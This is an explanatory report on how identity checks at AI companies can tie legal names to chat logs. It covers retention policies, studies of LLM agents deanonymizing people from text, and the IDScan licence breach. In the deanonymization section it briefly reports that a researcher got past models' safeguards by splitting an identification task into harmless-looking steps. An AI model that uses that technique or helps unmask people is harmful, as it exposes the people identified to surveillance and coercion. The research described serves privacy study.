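# Risks of linking verified identity to AI chat logs

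## How an identity check becomes attached to a chat log

AI chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini store users' prompts and files, along with the model's replies, in chat logs. A long log can cover somebody's health, job, debts and marriage. Until recently, the companies behind these products knew most users by an email address and perhaps a phone number or payment card. OpenAI began asking organisations that build on its models for a government ID in April 2025. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026.

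Identity verification establishes that a user is a particular legal person. An outside verification company normally collects and examines the documents. An age check only has to establish that a user is over 18, but people regularly confuse the two because the same companies sell both and often ask for the same documents.

A passport scan alone discloses little more than a hotel clerk sees at check-in, and a chat log with no name on it may be embarrassing but isn't tied to a particular person. The risk arises when someone can link them. Linkage is the ability to get from a chat log to a verified legal name, or from the name to the log, through shared account records, even if the two are stored separately.

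### One user, from passport to conversation

According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may see a verification prompt when trying to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine integrity check or another safety or compliance measure. The user then needs a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Scans, screenshots and mobile driving licences are not accepted.

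She photographs the document, and the image goes to Persona, the verification company Anthropic chose. She may then have to take a selfie. Persona matches the selfie to the ID photo and tests for "liveness", meaning that a real person and not a printed photo or a replayed video is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Face-matching software normally reduces each image to a list of measurements, called a face template, and declares a match if the two lists are close enough. Whoever holds a template can also compare it with photos taken elsewhere.

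Anthropic added a clause on identity checks to the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. The clause covers an image of the ID, the information on it (such as the ID number and date of birth), the user's photo or video, "facial geometry templates", and the result of the check. ConductAtlas reproduces the clause in its line-by-line comparison of the old and new policies.

Anthropic has to link the result to Ana's account to know whom to let through. That account already holds her email address, her payment details if she subscribes, and technical data about her device. It also holds her chats, which is why they reappear when she logs in. Two links therefore connect her passport to her chats: one from the chat log to the account, and one from the account to Persona's file.

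| Record | Who holds it | Published keeping time | What joins it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID photo and selfie | Persona; Anthropic can view them | None | A reference common to Persona's file and the account |
| Face template | Anthropic lists it as collected, without naming the holder | None | The same reference |
| Result of the check | Anthropic | None | The account |
| Account record | Anthropic | As long as "reasonably necessary" | The account |
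| Chat log | Anthropic | Until Ana deletes it, then up to 30 days; longer in some cases | The account |

Anthropic and Persona must share a reference that links an account to its verification record, because Anthropic says it can open these records through Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic does not publish what the reference is, but an account number, an email address or a session code would work equally well.

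Anthropic also says that it does not copy or store the images. That limit applies only to images, so Anthropic could still keep a typed copy of the name or date of birth, and the July policy is broad enough to allow it. Although the images are kept elsewhere, Anthropic, not Persona, is the "data controller", the party that decides how the data may be used and how long it is kept. Persona's help page for users of the discussion site Reddit describes the same arrangement, in which Reddit decides what to collect and why, and Persona acts on Reddit's instructions.

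Ana can now find out less about who has her passport photo and when they will delete it. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares the April and June 2026 versions of Anthropic's page. In both, Anthropic said that Persona must delete the data in line with limits Anthropic had set, but didn't say how long those limits were. By August, Anthropic had removed the sentence about deletion. It had also replaced the mention of Persona as the only other party to the data with "our fraud prevention partners". Anthropic may have made these changes only to accommodate business verification, which it added to the page in the same period.

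### Five degrees of linkage

Some checks tie a name to a log less closely than Ana's. It helps to distinguish five arrangements, and a single user can be in more than one.

1. Email only. The user gives an address and whatever name they like. Anyone who wants the legal name has to go to the email provider, or trace the IP address, which OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) includes in the data it logs. Either route may lead nowhere. A phone number tightens things somewhat, and OpenAI does not let users unlink one from an existing account.
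2. Payment card. The AI company has billing details but has not itself checked who the payer is. The bank that issued the card usually has. OpenAI may keep payment records for accounting and disputes after a user deletes other data.
3. An "adult" flag. The AI company learns that the user passed an age check and nothing else.
4. A verified name at the verification company. The AI company has a result and a way to look up the file behind it. Ana's case is at least this close.
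5. A verified name at the AI company. The name sits in the account record, and anyone who gets into the account database finds name and log together.

A flag marking a user as an adult discloses less about them than a payment card does. Even before any ID check, a subscriber who pays by card could be traced to a legal name by anyone able to compel the bank to answer. For that subscriber, identity verification adds a document number, a face and more certainty about the name, since the card may belong to a parent or an employer. For somebody using a free account and a throwaway email address, it adds nearly all of the identifying information.

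Keeping a user's name at Persona instead of Anthropic gives the user considerable protection against theft, because a thief who breaches only one of the companies gets either the conversations or the passports, but not both. It gives much less protection against a court. Anthropic can look up the file at Persona, so an order addressed to Anthropic may be enough to connect the name to the conversations.

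Claude's age checks, run by a different firm, Yoti, come fairly close to producing only an adult flag. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a user who seems to be under 18 can take a selfie for an age estimate, upload an ID, or share an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the images and documents as soon as the check is done, and Anthropic receives a pass or a fail. Yoti (2025) adds that its age-estimation model is not trained to recognise faces or match them against a database, so an estimate need not produce a template that could find the same person again. These descriptions come from the two companies themselves. They are also slightly at odds with Anthropic's July policy, whose clause on ID images and face templates covers age checks as well as identity checks.

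### OpenAI and Character.AI

OpenAI asks for documents under two separate systems, one about age and one about access.

ChatGPT's age system does not require a document at first. It launched on consumer plans on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). Software guesses whether a user is under 18 from signals that include the general topics they talk about, the times of day they log on and the age of the account (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Accounts judged to be under 18 move to a teen version with stricter content rules. An adult moved there by mistake can stay or verify their age through Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

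Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI says it never receives either. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age estimate, which reveals more than whether the user is an adult. A full date of birth, combined with the name on the account and a rough location from the IP address, greatly reduces the number of people the user could be, and it is not deleted after a week like the ID. The seven-day rule limits what a thief could take from Persona, but it does little to prevent chat logs from being linked to a person once these details are in the account record.

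Age prediction spares most people from showing a document, but it draws on what they talk about. Verifying with Persona switches the prediction off. Adults who care about privacy therefore have to choose between letting software profile their conversations and giving Persona a copy of their face, and it is not obvious which is worse.

The burden also falls unevenly on users. *Age Assurance Online* (KGI, 2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, notes that a face estimate works for anyone with a camera but is inaccurate near the age threshold. A 19-year-old is therefore likely to need a fallback such as an ID far more often than a 50-year-old. KGI concludes that a system has to support several signals because no single one is enough. It recommends letting users choose the most private one available to them, because a fixed sequence of checks protects them less.

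OpenAI's other system applies to its API, which developers use to build software on its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that a "Verified Organization" status, which would require a government ID, would unlock advanced models. The requirements have since grown, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes business verification (legal name, address, tax or registration number) and identity verification (a physical ID and, on request, a selfie). Some products require both. Developers who fail verification keep their existing access.

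In that process, a person may verify only one account or organisation. Enforcing that rule requires a record of who has verified before, so some trace of identity must be kept after the check, perhaps a document number, a face template or a scrambled version of either. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps this trace. The company also reserves the right to ask ordinary users for a copy of a government ID on compliance and security grounds. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. It is unclear which company ends up with that copy, so these users could be at either of the two closest degrees of linkage.

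Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, adopted ID checks because of concerns about child safety. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. To identify those users, it combined its own tools with Persona's, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. An automatic analysis of login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties was supposed to clear most users. For those who had to show an ID, PiunikaWeb (2025) relayed the company's assurances that Persona would keep the document for one week and that Character.AI would never have direct access to it. On those terms, Character.AI is near the loose end of the scale, though the assurances don't cover the conversations.

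### How long the conversations last

Once a company has truly deleted a chat, nobody can use a passport to find it, so how long the company keeps chat logs matters as much as how long it keeps ID photos. The table gives the retention rules for consumers from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The Claude figures date from July 2026, the Gemini ones from October and the ChatGPT ones from November.

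| Product | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Chats that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Gone from back-end systems within 30 days | Flagged: up to 2 years, with safety scores up to 7. Sent as feedback: 5 years. Training allowed: up to 5 years, de-identified |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Security or legal need: no fixed period. Already de-identified: outside the deletion rule |
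| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Gone, unless a human reviewer has seen the chat | Human-reviewed: up to 3 years, whatever the user deletes |

Private modes shorten these periods but don't eliminate them. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps chats for 72 hours if they are temporary or if the user has turned off activity saving.

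Identity checks matter most for the right-hand column. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the new ID requirement would apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). But Anthropic also keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. So when the flag came from what a user typed, rather than from something like a suspicious login, the people who must show ID are the same people whose conversations the company keeps longest. Checking few users keeps the number of linked records small, but it also concentrates those records among conversations that a classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly.

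If OpenAI bans an account for breaking its usage policies, it may retain the data to protect its services from fraud and abuse, and it states no limit on how long.

De-identification removes names and account details from a log, which breaks the log's link to the account as long as the company cannot restore it. Anthropic said in a since-replaced version of its *Privacy Policy* that it separated flagged material from the user ID to train its safety models, but could re-identify it to enforce its rules against the user responsible. OpenAI now commits not to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. None of these measures removes what people disclose about themselves in the text.

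Business customers could once avoid chat storage through zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering. Since 9 June 2026, that option has not covered Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage on every platform that offers them, on the grounds that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, show up only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these chats, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in some circumstances, such as after an automatic flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

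Records can also change hands. Both Anthropic and OpenAI provide for the transfer of personal data in a merger or a bankruptcy.

### Why the companies check at all

Companies give abuse prevention as their first reason for checking identity. Anthropic says its checks help prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. A related motive is controlling access to restricted capabilities. OpenAI gives verified organisations access to models that unverified developers cannot use, and AI companies run similar verified-access programmes for security work.

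Child-safety law is the other big driver of identity checks, though it requires less identification than people might expect. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed California's SB 243 as signed in October 2025. According to TechInformed, the law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, to have a protocol for messages about self-harm, and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a human. To send those reminders to children, a company needs some idea of which users are children. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that an "over 18" tick-box will no longer be enough under SB 243 and Britain's Online Safety Act.

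That still leaves many options between a tick-box and a passport. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which Newsom signed in the same month, has parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone or computer. The device maker then passes one of four age brackets to apps. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* reports that the act does not require photo ID, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap supported it. On 10 September 2026 Newsom enacted 13 more child-safety bills, one of which limits how teenagers may interact with chatbots (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). McConvey (2026), in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, describes the package as an attempt to make device-level checks the standard. If it succeeds, a chatbot company could comply by using an age bracket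 from the phone, without ever seeing a document. The law therefore explains why these companies want to know users' ages much better than it explains why any of them should need a name.

### Four risks

Surveillance is the use of linked records by a government or the company itself to learn what a named person asked or who asked a particular thing. It depends on the logs still existing, which the user does not always control. In OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*, a court issued a preservation order requiring the company to keep records it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that its normal 30-day deletion applied unless the law required it to keep a chat. The case did not itself involve surveillance, since the newspaper was not trying to identify individual users, but it shows how the logs needed for surveillance can be kept.

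In September 2025, the outside firm that handled customer service for the chat platform Discord had a security incident. The vendors that check ages for Discord were not involved, according to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. Sensitive records can therefore be exposed to suppliers other than the one hired to check identity, for example when an appeal against a failed check moves documents between them.

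A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful reading, asking or speaking because they fear being watched. In a hypothetical case, a nurse who drinks too much wants to ask a chatbot how dangerous it is to stop suddenly. She remembers that she verified her account with her driving licence, thinks of her professional registration, and closes the window, even though nobody has looked at her chats and perhaps nobody ever would have.

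Coercion is the use of a linked record to force someone to do something, usually by threatening to expose or report them. In another invented example, a man discusses his relationship with another man in a country where such relationships are a crime, and a thief obtains his chats along with the name from his passport. The thief demands money every month. An email address would have been enough to send the demand, but the verified name makes it much harder for the man to deny that the chats are his. The thief can also use it to find out which employer, family and police force to threaten him with.

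## Experiments on identifying people from their text

People tell chatbots so much about themselves that a chat log may identify its author even without a name on it. The more often this happens, the less risk linking a passport to the account adds. Researchers have tested how often people can be identified from their text, using search queries, forum posts, interviews and, more recently, real chat logs.

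### The AOL search logs

On 4 August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries, typed by some 650,000 users over three months, for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each screen name with a number, but all of a user's queries were still listed under the same number. In *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) passed on a warning from TechCrunch that people often search for their own names and those of friends and family. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it.

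Five days after the release, *The New York Times* published *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), which named one of the users. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision, and several people with the last name Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. An AOL spokesman said he knew of no other such case.

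Twenty years later, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same AOL logs to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next step. They excluded histories in which users had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Reporters had done this work in 2006, but the agent did it without help. Because the researchers chose promising histories, the result doesn't show what share of AOL users in general could be identified.

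### Guessing traits

Identification usually starts with inferring the writer's traits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight traits, including age, sex, location, occupation and income, from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the location was Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After a commercial tool removed place names, GPT-4 still got location right 55% of the time, down from 86%.

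That experiment scored answers against the researchers' own readings of the profiles, and counted only the traits they felt fairly sure about. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful readers on traits those readers could identify.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) checked a model's guesses about ChatGPT users against the users' own survey answers. The users, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, donated their complete ChatGPT histories. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, mostly about work, education, habits and mood. Fewer than 2% of the messages with personal information were about the user's age or gender. The researchers removed the messages in which people described themselves and gave the rest of 1,057 users' histories to an open-weight model, which anyone can download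 and run. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

Llama 3.3's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and placed nearly half of the Pakistani users in another country, often the United States or Britain. It identified none of the users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Stronger models would probably do better, but a passport gives date of birth, sex and nationality without any guessing.

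### How few traits it takes

Suppose a chat reveals that its author lives in a city of 100,000 people, has a job held by 1 person in 500, and has a birthday on 12 March. The job cuts 100,000 people to 200, and the birthday cuts 200 to about half a person:

100,000 × 1/500 × 1/365 ≈ 0.55

The figure of 0.55 is an average, and most descriptions this specific would fit nobody in the city. This one fits at least the author, so 0.55 is best read as the expected number of *other* residents who fit it. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard approximation for rare events, the chance that there are no others is e^−0.55, or about 58%. Someone who stopped looking after finding one matching resident would have identified the author about 77% of the time ((1 − e^−0.55)/0.55).

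Multiplying the fractions is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that the job is as common in this city as elsewhere and that people who do it don't cluster around certain birthdays. The birthday assumption is close enough to true, but a job is often more or less common in one city than in others. If the city grew up around one large employer, 1 resident in 50 might have the job. The expected number of other people who match would then be 5.5, and the first match would be the author only 18% of the time. If only 1 resident in 5,000 has the job, the expected number falls to 0.055, and there is about a 95% chance that no one else matches.

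Clues can also overlap. Suppose the job is ward nurse, and the chat also reveals that the author works in a hospital, as 1 resident in 40 does. All ward nurses work in hospitals, so the extra clue adds nothing and the answer stays at 0.55. Dividing by 40 would wrongly give 0.014.

OpenAI receives a full date of birth from some of its age checks, which narrows down who a user could be far more than the day and month alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

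This arithmetic can only show that a description fits one person. Identifying that person requires a list of residents with their jobs and birthdays. When a lot of information about someone is public, the web can serve as that list.

### From a description to a name

Lermen and colleagues ran the largest recent tests. The simplest test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and told an AI agent to identify the user. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

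The other tests matched people within fixed collections of profiles because web searches are hard to study at scale. One model summarised each person's text, software shortlisted the most similar summaries, and a stronger model compared the candidates. The attack produced a guess only if confidence in the match was high enough.

In the table, recall is the share of findable people whom the attack correctly named or matched. Precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

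| Task | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Name a scientist from a redacted interview | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a large film forum to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |

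An older matching method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, identified 0.1% of the people in the LinkedIn task. Increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered recall only from 68% to 55%, at 90% precision. People who wrote more were easier to identify. Among the film fans, recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for users with ten or more. This suggests that a long chat history also makes a person easier to identify.

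These rates may not hold for the general public. People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide their identity, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overestimate recall for people who are. In most of their tests, everyone also had a match to find. They calculated that the Reddit attack would keep 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but that figure must depend on there being no false alarms among the roughly 5,000 people tested who had no match. A single false alarm would have pushed the precision below 5%.

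The scientists in the table are closer to the real problem because they had been promised some anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work with off-the-shelf tools, and got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps. But unlike most people, scientists publish detailed descriptions of their work. When Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, because they had no list of the interviewees' real identities to check against.

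To be able to check the systems' answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page about themselves. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of them. The difference between that and 3.4% probably depends more on how much information about each person is online than on the software.

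Two of their other results show that the attack is more practical than the headline accuracy suggests. The six strongest search-enabled systems were right 89% to 97% of the time when they marked a name as high-confidence, so an attacker can tell which guesses to trust. Masking the names of people, places and organisations also did little to prevent identification. At least one system still succeeded on 85% of a sample of transcripts that had been identifiable before.

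### Tests on real chat logs

Ko and colleagues also tested whether people could be identified from ChatGPT logs. From 1,916 sessions they selected 30 conversations with private content, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the conversations to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified one person. It used location and affiliation to find a broad group, the person's role and research topic to narrow that to one field, and hints about publications to reach a few candidates. It then picked out the person by comparing the timing of events in the chats with public career histories. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group.

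An AI company can recognise its own customers from its chat logs, without using the web. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) considered a person who switches from a long-used normal account to a relay service, which removes the account details and IP address before passing prompts on. They converted each conversation to a list of numbers representing its content and style, then looked for the closest match among conversations from known users.

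Among programmers using coding assistants, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of known users, though there were only about 30 of them. Among users of a general chatbot, the rate was up to 10%, out of 500 to 1,500 people. Rewriting the prompts to disguise them barely reduced the attack's success.

Both results come with a 10% false acceptance rate, meaning the attack wrongly matched one stranger in ten to a known account. If 100 known users and 900 strangers used the relay, the attack would, at the general-chatbot rates, correctly match at most 10 users and wrongly match about 90 strangers. An AI company could use such matches as leads, but acting on one alone would be reckless.

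Pham and colleagues' attack also identifies only an account, and whether that reveals the owner depends on what the account contains. If the owner has verified their identity with a passport, every old chat becomes a sample of a named person's writing that can be compared with text from elsewhere. No experiment has tested this with verified accounts, but the matching step would be the same.

### What a verified name adds

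Anyone who has only the text of a chat has to work out who wrote it from the text itself, as the researchers did in these experiments. This includes anyone given the 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs at issue in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit and anyone reading chats that users have shared publicly. With the records of the writer's verified account as well, they could look up the name.

Looking up a verified user's identity in a database costs next to nothing and works for every verified user. Identifying people from their text is much more expensive. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, one pass over a million logs would cost $1 million to $4 million. With Wen and Li's 3.4% success rate on real interviews, each person found would cost very roughly $30 to $120, not counting the cost of checking the answer. The two teams used different systems, so this is only a guide to scale.

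Verification also identifies people who revealed nothing about themselves. A user who asks a chatbot how to word a resignation letter, or what dose of a medicine is dangerous, may never mention a town or a job, and text analysis can't reliably identify that person. If the 3.4% figure is roughly right for ordinary professionals, the biggest effect of verification by far is to expose the other 96.6%, whom text analysis alone would not have identified.

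Verified identity also makes an identification more certain. If an agent picks a man out from his writing alone, he can reply that the description fits somebody else, and in the worked example he would have nearly a one in four chance of being right. Once his driving licence and selfie are attached to the account, he has to argue that somebody else was using it. A verified record can also help bystanders, because text matching sometimes picks out the wrong person and the record can clear them.

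The main objection is that ordinary accounts already identify most users through their payment cards, IP addresses and email addresses. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) recorded what 42 chatbot sites sent to outside tracking companies in May 2026. Half of the sites sent conversation titles, which usually summarise what the user asked, and nine sent the prompts word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversations in some form, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. An advertising firm can therefore learn what a person asked, and have a good idea who they are, without an identity check.

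The objection is mostly right for subscribers who pay by card. It is weaker for people on free accounts, since a family, an office or a student residence may share one IP address. Tracing a card or an IP address also means going through another company. The police can compel that company to answer. A thief who steals the chat database can't, but doesn't need to if the database also contains verified names.

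### The account holder and the author

An identity check shows that someone presented a document to a camera on one day, but it doesn't show who typed a prompt three months later. A child might use a parent's laptop. Colleagues share logins, thieves steal passwords, and an AI agent with access to an account can write its own prompts. To show who typed something, an investigator needs other evidence, such as which device sent the prompt, where that device was, and who else could unlock it.

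Comparing a disputed chat with the account's other chats might help a little in judging whether the same person wrote it. This is easier than searching for the author among thousands of people, as Pham and colleagues did. But half of the general-chatbot conversations in their data contained 45 words or fewer from the user, which is not much text to compare.

Even when the account holder typed the words, they may be about somebody else. People paste in other people's emails, ask on behalf of a parent, and write fiction. Zaman and Garimella found riddles written in the first person, which a careless reader could take for confessions. Thelma Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", and a reader who saw them under her name could have thought she was seriously ill. She told Barbaro and Zeller that she had been looking things up for her friends to ease their worries.

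## Breaches of identity-verification companies

An identity check leaves someone holding a picture of a passport or driving licence, at least for a while. In 2026, thieves took millions of these pictures from a company that scans licences for shops and car-rental desks. In 2025, other thieves took a smaller number from the customer-support system of the chat platform Discord. These thefts are evidence of how companies lose ID documents, but neither included AI chats, so any conclusions about chatbot users rest on analogy.

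### IDScan

IDScan.net, based in Louisiana, sells VeriScan, which reads driving licences at counters and doors. The company lists Hertz, Target and FedEx among its customers, and more than 1,000 cannabis dispensaries use its checks. Staff scan the customer's licence, and the image goes to IDScan's cloud.

On 31 August 2026 a source alerted the security journalist Brian Krebs to Nexus, a new service advertising on a Russian cybercrime forum. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day that the sellers were offering Krebs's own driving licence as a free sample. They claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with 10 million identification cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards.

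That record held six timestamped images, showing the front and back of the licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Krebs used the timestamps to find the source. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives if he could look them up, and found records for nine. All nine had been travelling on or very near the dates in their records. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and the timestamps on his mother's licence were seconds apart from his own because both had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, had not rented a car, but a Las Vegas dispensary had scanned his licence during his trip. IDScan listed Hertz as a customer and had announced a contract with the dispensary chain.

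This was circumstantial evidence, but IDScan confirmed a breach within days. In its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the company says that an intruder had access to part of its cloud from 4 April to 2 September, and that it first received information about the problem around 1 September, about five months after the access began.

IDScan has not explained how the intruder got in. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) cites a filing the company made in Illinois, which says that IDScan restricted or shut down some of its APIs after the breach, including those for client accounts. Other software can fetch records through these APIs, so the intruder may have used a customer's access to download records in bulk. IDScan may also have restricted them as a general precaution.

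### 153 million licences or 13 million people

The sellers and the company have given very different figures, and IDScan has also changed its starting date by three days.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Number | Period of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August to 1 September | The sellers on Nexus | More than 153 million licences | "Over a year" |
| 17 September | IDScan, in its Illinois filing | 13 to 15 million people | 1 April to 2 September |
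| 29 September | IDScan, in its updated website notice | None | 4 April to 2 September |

Krebs checked the sellers' number by running a blank search on Nexus. The search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million documents of all kinds, close to the roughly 170 million the sellers advertised in total. But the page count came from the sellers' website, so the check shows only that their figures were consistent with each other.

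The most likely reason for most of the gap is that the sellers counted scans and IDScan counted people. Someone who visits a dispensary every two weeks could produce 26 scans a year. For the two figures to describe the same theft, people would need to have been scanned 10 to 12 times each on average (153 million divided by 15 million or 13 million). That seems plausible for regulars at a bar or dispensary, but high for people who rent a car twice a year. The six images in Krebs's record don't help explain the gap, because they all belonged to one search result.

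IDScan's estimate may be too low. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so if the thieves had 15 million people's licences, a random American driver would have about a 1 in 16 chance of being among them. Krebs would then have expected to find about one of the people he asked, but he found nine. His friends and relatives are not a random sample, because they travel and rent from Hertz, and families travel together. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

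IDScan called its estimate preliminary and did not explain in the filing how it reached it. It said it had not seen all the stolen data because full access "required payment", which Whittaker took to imply a ransom demand. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, read similar wording in the company's first notice as an attempt to play down the breach by indicating that the thieves were not giving the data away. The simplest explanation may be that Nexus was a shop that charged for each record. Nexus went offline soon after Krebs's first story, which makes it much harder for outsiders to count the records.

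IDScan advertised more than 21 million verifications a month, or about 700,000 a day. At that rate, it would have made about 108 million scans between 1 April and 2 September, so even a thief who copied all of them would have needed older records to reach 153 million licences. Nexus did have older records, including Krebs's licence, which Hertz scanned in June 2025. Either the intruder was inside IDScan's systems long before April 2026, as the sellers claimed, or IDScan was still storing old scans when the intruder arrived. The timestamps can't settle which, because they show only when each licence was scanned.

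Nexus also added nearly 400,000 licences in one day while Krebs was watching. At that rate, adding 153 million would take about 380 days, which matches the sellers' claim of "over a year". But a thief copying an archive might not upload it at a steady pace, so one day's figure is not conclusive.

Later documents have not narrowed the range much. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on 28 September that a filing listed 13 million people, the bottom of IDScan's own range. The company's notice the next day gives no total. Better numbers may come from class actions or from Canada's privacy commissioner. *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the lawsuits in early September. According to *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws* (Smalley, 2026), the commissioner is investigating both IDScan's security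 and whether it notified victims properly. IDScan's first notice, posted on 4 September, instructed search engines not to list the page.

### Why the scans were still there

Car-rental staff need to see a licence when they hand over the keys, but it is much less clear why a scan from June 2025 was still available to steal in 2026.

IDScan's default settings are the most likely explanation. According to the company's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, a new VeriScan account collects everything on an ID and keeps every record unless the customer changes the settings. According to an older help page, titled *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, the software already did this by default. Customers can set records to delete automatically after one of several periods, from eight hours to a year.

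It is unclear whether all of IDScan's customers could change the retention setting. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reported in December that those on the cheapest plan could not. Another version of the help page lists automatic deletion on every plan, so IDScan may have revised it. In both versions, a business that never opened the settings menu would have kept its customers' licences indefinitely.

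Businesses also have a reason to leave the keep-everything default in place. IDScan tells them on the same page that visitor data can be valuable for retail and marketing. The one exception to the default is US military IDs, whose images VeriScan deletes automatically because federal law restricts copying them.

A business that stops using the service may not know what happens to its old scans. Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it had not used VeriScan since February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts. IDScan told Caesars that the breach should not affect the company, but IDScan's website still listed Caesars as a client in September 2026.

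Craig Keefner, an analyst at The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell ID scanners, argues that the problem goes well beyond IDScan. He blames a general habit of archiving scans that businesses need only for a yes-or-no decision. In September 2026 his group examined the published policies of 26 vendors and found that ten gave no information about how long they keep ID images. The survey didn't cover actual practice, so some of those ten may delete images promptly without mentioning it, but a customer at the counter can't tell.

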